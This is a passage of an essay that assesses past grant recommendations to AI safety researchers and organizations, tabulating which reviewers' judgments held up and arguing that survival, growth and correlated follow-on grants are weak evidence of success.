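Habryka backed Miles in 2019 for his skill with video, and Sempere's 2021 evaluation covered the next two years. Since then Miles has published much less often on his own channel. In June 2024 he released *AI Ruined My Year*, a long video on a year of AI news. He has also narrated videos for another channel, Rational Animations, and started a website that answers common questions about AI safety. Habryka had hoped that Miles would use his skills to help other organizations, so counting only the videos on his own channel would understate what the grant led to.

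Others have since confirmed that video was worth trying. The careers charity 80,000 Hours started a channel whose 2025 film about the *AI 2027* scenario drew millions of views. In his application, Miles also said he wanted to interest technically minded young people in AI safety as a career. Nobody has published a count of the researchers who came to the field through his videos, or an estimate of how many would have come anyway.

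Turner's case is a good test because Habryka praised the way he worked but doubted his project, research on impact measures. Impact measures have not become a standard tool at AI companies. Turner moved on to proving results about when AI systems tend to seek power, one of which Larks reviewed in 2021, and then to steering language models by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to their internal activity while they run. He now works at Google DeepMind. The grant succeeded by Habryka's standard, but the outcome gives less support to the researchers who backed it because they liked impact measures.

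Wentworth received $30,000 in November 2019 to develop a theory of abstraction. An abstraction is a short summary of something that keeps the information that is relevant from far away, as the temperature of a gas summarizes the motion of its molecules. Wentworth proposed that very different minds would settle on many of the same summaries. If so, an AI system would probably contain something close to human concepts such as "tree" or "person", and researchers could look for these concepts and use them to specify a goal.

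Habryka supported him because alignment researchers vouched for him and several leading ones had engaged with his posts. They were right that he would persist and others would take an interest. He has worked on the theory ever since, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $258,000 for his research and $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell.

The theory is harder to assess. In 2023 three researchers argued in a long critique that the proofs so far did not establish the main claims and that there was little experimental work. The shortage of experiments is a particular problem for a grant whose one-line description promised a "tight feedback loop" with real systems. Wentworth and Lorell have since proved further results, but no AI company is known to use them. Even after six years of work by a capable person, a theory of this kind could still take decades to become useful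 or turn out to be wrong.

### The verdicts

The table lists the main judgments. Some subjects have several rows, because reviewers were right about one thing and wrong about another.

| Subject | Judgment | Who and when | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Irreplaceable if its view is right | Larks, 2017 | Others, many of them former colleagues, continue the research | Contradicted |
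| MIRI | Its new research directions are promising | Long-Term Future Fund, 2018 | MIRI wound the programme down | Contradicted |
| MIRI | Its secret research deserves no credit yet | Larks, 2018 | MIRI called the results disappointing | Supported |
| FHI | Its research is likely to be useful | Larks, 2016 | Oxford closed it in 2024 for other reasons | Not testable |
| FHI | Fundraising will resume in 2022 | FHI, as told to Larks, 2021 | The freeze did not lift as expected | Contradicted |
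| CHAI | Does not need more money | Larks, 2017 | Held $11 million in 2021 and spent less than planned | Supported |
| CSER | Many staff work on other subjects | Larks, 2021 | Outlived its grants | Not testable |
| GCRI | Very productive for its budget | Larks, 2017 | Stayed small | Not testable |
| AI Impacts | Worth a small donation | Larks, 2017 | Repeated its survey on a larger scale | Supported |
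| Ought | Strong team | Long-Term Future Fund, 2018 | Built Elicit and attracted investors | Supported |
| Ought | Its approach to alignment is worth trying | Long-Term Future Fund, 2018 | AI companies mostly chose another method | Not testable |
| CFAR | May not keep up its earlier impact | Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | Introductory workshops became rare | Supported |
| AI Safety Camp | Effects very likely positive | Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | A later camp produced a well-known result | Supported |
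| Roam Research | Can attract outside investors | Habryka, November 2019 | Raised $9 million in 2020 | Supported |
| Miles | Unusually good at video | Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | Large audience and work for other channels | Supported |
| Miles | Videos will draw in researchers | Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | Nobody has counted them | Not testable |
| Turner | Strong researcher, doubtful topic | Long-Term Future Fund, April 2019 | Changed topic and joined Google DeepMind | Supported |
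| Wentworth | Promising theory of abstraction | Habryka, November 2019 | More theorems, no known use | Not testable |

Nine of the 18 judgments are supported, three are contradicted and six are not testable. The supported judgments are mostly about whether people were capable, whether an organization needed money, or whether a doubt was justified. None of them is a reviewer's hope that a particular line of research would make AI safer. Some were easy to get right, such as the judgment that CHAI had enough money.

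Different rules would also have given different totals. Several verdicts each depend on a single event, and AI Safety Camp would probably be "not testable" if one team had picked a different project.

### Why survival, growth and new grants prove little

Several of these organizations are still operating, but that is weak evidence that the reviewers were right. In 2021, MIRI had money for 5.2 years of planned spending and CHAI for 6.2 years, enough to last until early 2027 and early 2028 without raising more. It was therefore nearly certain that both would still be open in October 2026, even if their work after 2021 was useless. FHI had a better research record than most of the groups that outlasted it, but the university closed it.

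Growth is also weak evidence when the whole field is growing. Coefficient Giving's spending on technical AI safety more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, so a group whose budget doubled in that time grew more slowly than Coefficient's spending did.

A new grant is less informative than it looks, because the funders who examine an organization also rely on one another. When Habryka explained his support for MIRI in 2019, one reason he gave was that so many others he trusted had supported it, including Open Philanthropy, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Future of Life Institute and Jaan Tallinn. The Berkeley initiative was passing on Tallinn's money, so those two were largely one donor. Open Philanthropy had paid for part of the Future of Life Institute's grant competition, so the other two weren't fully separate either.

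The funders also fund each other. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund's largest recommendation was $2.1 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, was also a Recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in that year's later round.

The 2025 recommendation of Wentworth is a weak check on the 2019 one, because much the same group of people formed both opinions from much the same evidence. Habryka judged Wentworth partly by the response to his posts on the Alignment Forum, which Habryka's team runs. Many of the people who later evaluated Wentworth's applications read the same site. Habryka also runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that was to receive Wentworth's 2025 money. None of this is improper, and Lightcone doesn't choose whom Tallinn funds.

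To see how much this matters, suppose half of all projects are good, and a funder that evaluates projects independently approves 70 percent of the good ones and 30 percent of the bad ones.

| How the second and third funders decide | Chance that a project approved by all three is good |
|---|---|
| Both look for themselves | 93% |
| Each copies the first funder half the time | 80% |
| Both always copy the first funder | 70% |

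With pure copying, the second and third grants add nothing to the first. Outsiders see three grants in every case, so they can't tell which row applies.

A grant total can also hide disagreement. In 2019 Habryka wrote that he wasn't very excited about GovAI's work, although he trusted many of the people around it. By 2025 GovAI had become independent and much better known, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $756,000 for it. Of that, $318,000 came from the Fairness Track, $431,000 from the simulated average of all the Recommenders, $7,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Main Track. Informed people still disagreed about GovAI, as they had in 2019, so the total alone does not show that Habryka had been wrong.

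The lack of a grant is just as hard to interpret. CHAI, CSER, GCRI and AI Impacts are missing from the 2025 list. The fund doesn't publish rejections, so readers can't know whether these groups failed to persuade the Recommenders, already had enough money, or never applied.

Better evidence comes from people who gain nothing by agreeing with the original funder. Meta had no reason to favor FHI when it tested its models on TruthfulQA, and most researchers who cite the coin experiment had no stake in AI Safety Camp.

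### Organizations the early reviews could not cover

Larks's last review had entries for seven of the organizations that received recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round: MIRI, GovAI, Lightcone, AI Safety Camp, the Center on Long-Term Risk, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and Rethink Priorities. They account for about $4.8 million, or 14 percent, of the round's $34.3 million. Most of the rest went to AI groups that Larks never reviewed, and some went to biosecurity and other causes.

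Many of them did not exist in 2021. They include Palisade Research ($1.13 million), which demonstrates dangerous behaviour in AI systems, the AI Policy Institute ($1.64 million), which polls Americans about AI, and FAR AI ($919,000), a technical research group. METR's work began after Larks stopped writing his reviews. Anthropic, now one of the most important AI companies, got only a few lines in his last one.

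The early reviews could not cover organizations that didn't exist yet, which limits what donors could have gained from even a perfect ranking of the groups available in 2016. Much of today's AI safety funding goes to groups founded since then, and a donor who wanted to be early had to find people before they had an organization to review.

In August 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 to David Manheim, an independent researcher. He later founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $82,000 in 2025.

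In his 2021 review, Larks covered the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a collaboration between students and faculty, but didn't mention MATS, which was growing out of it. He described the initiative in one sentence and reviewed one piece of its research, on what spies in the Manhattan Project might teach people about AI. At the end of 2021, MATS had only a handful of fellows and no papers for him to review.
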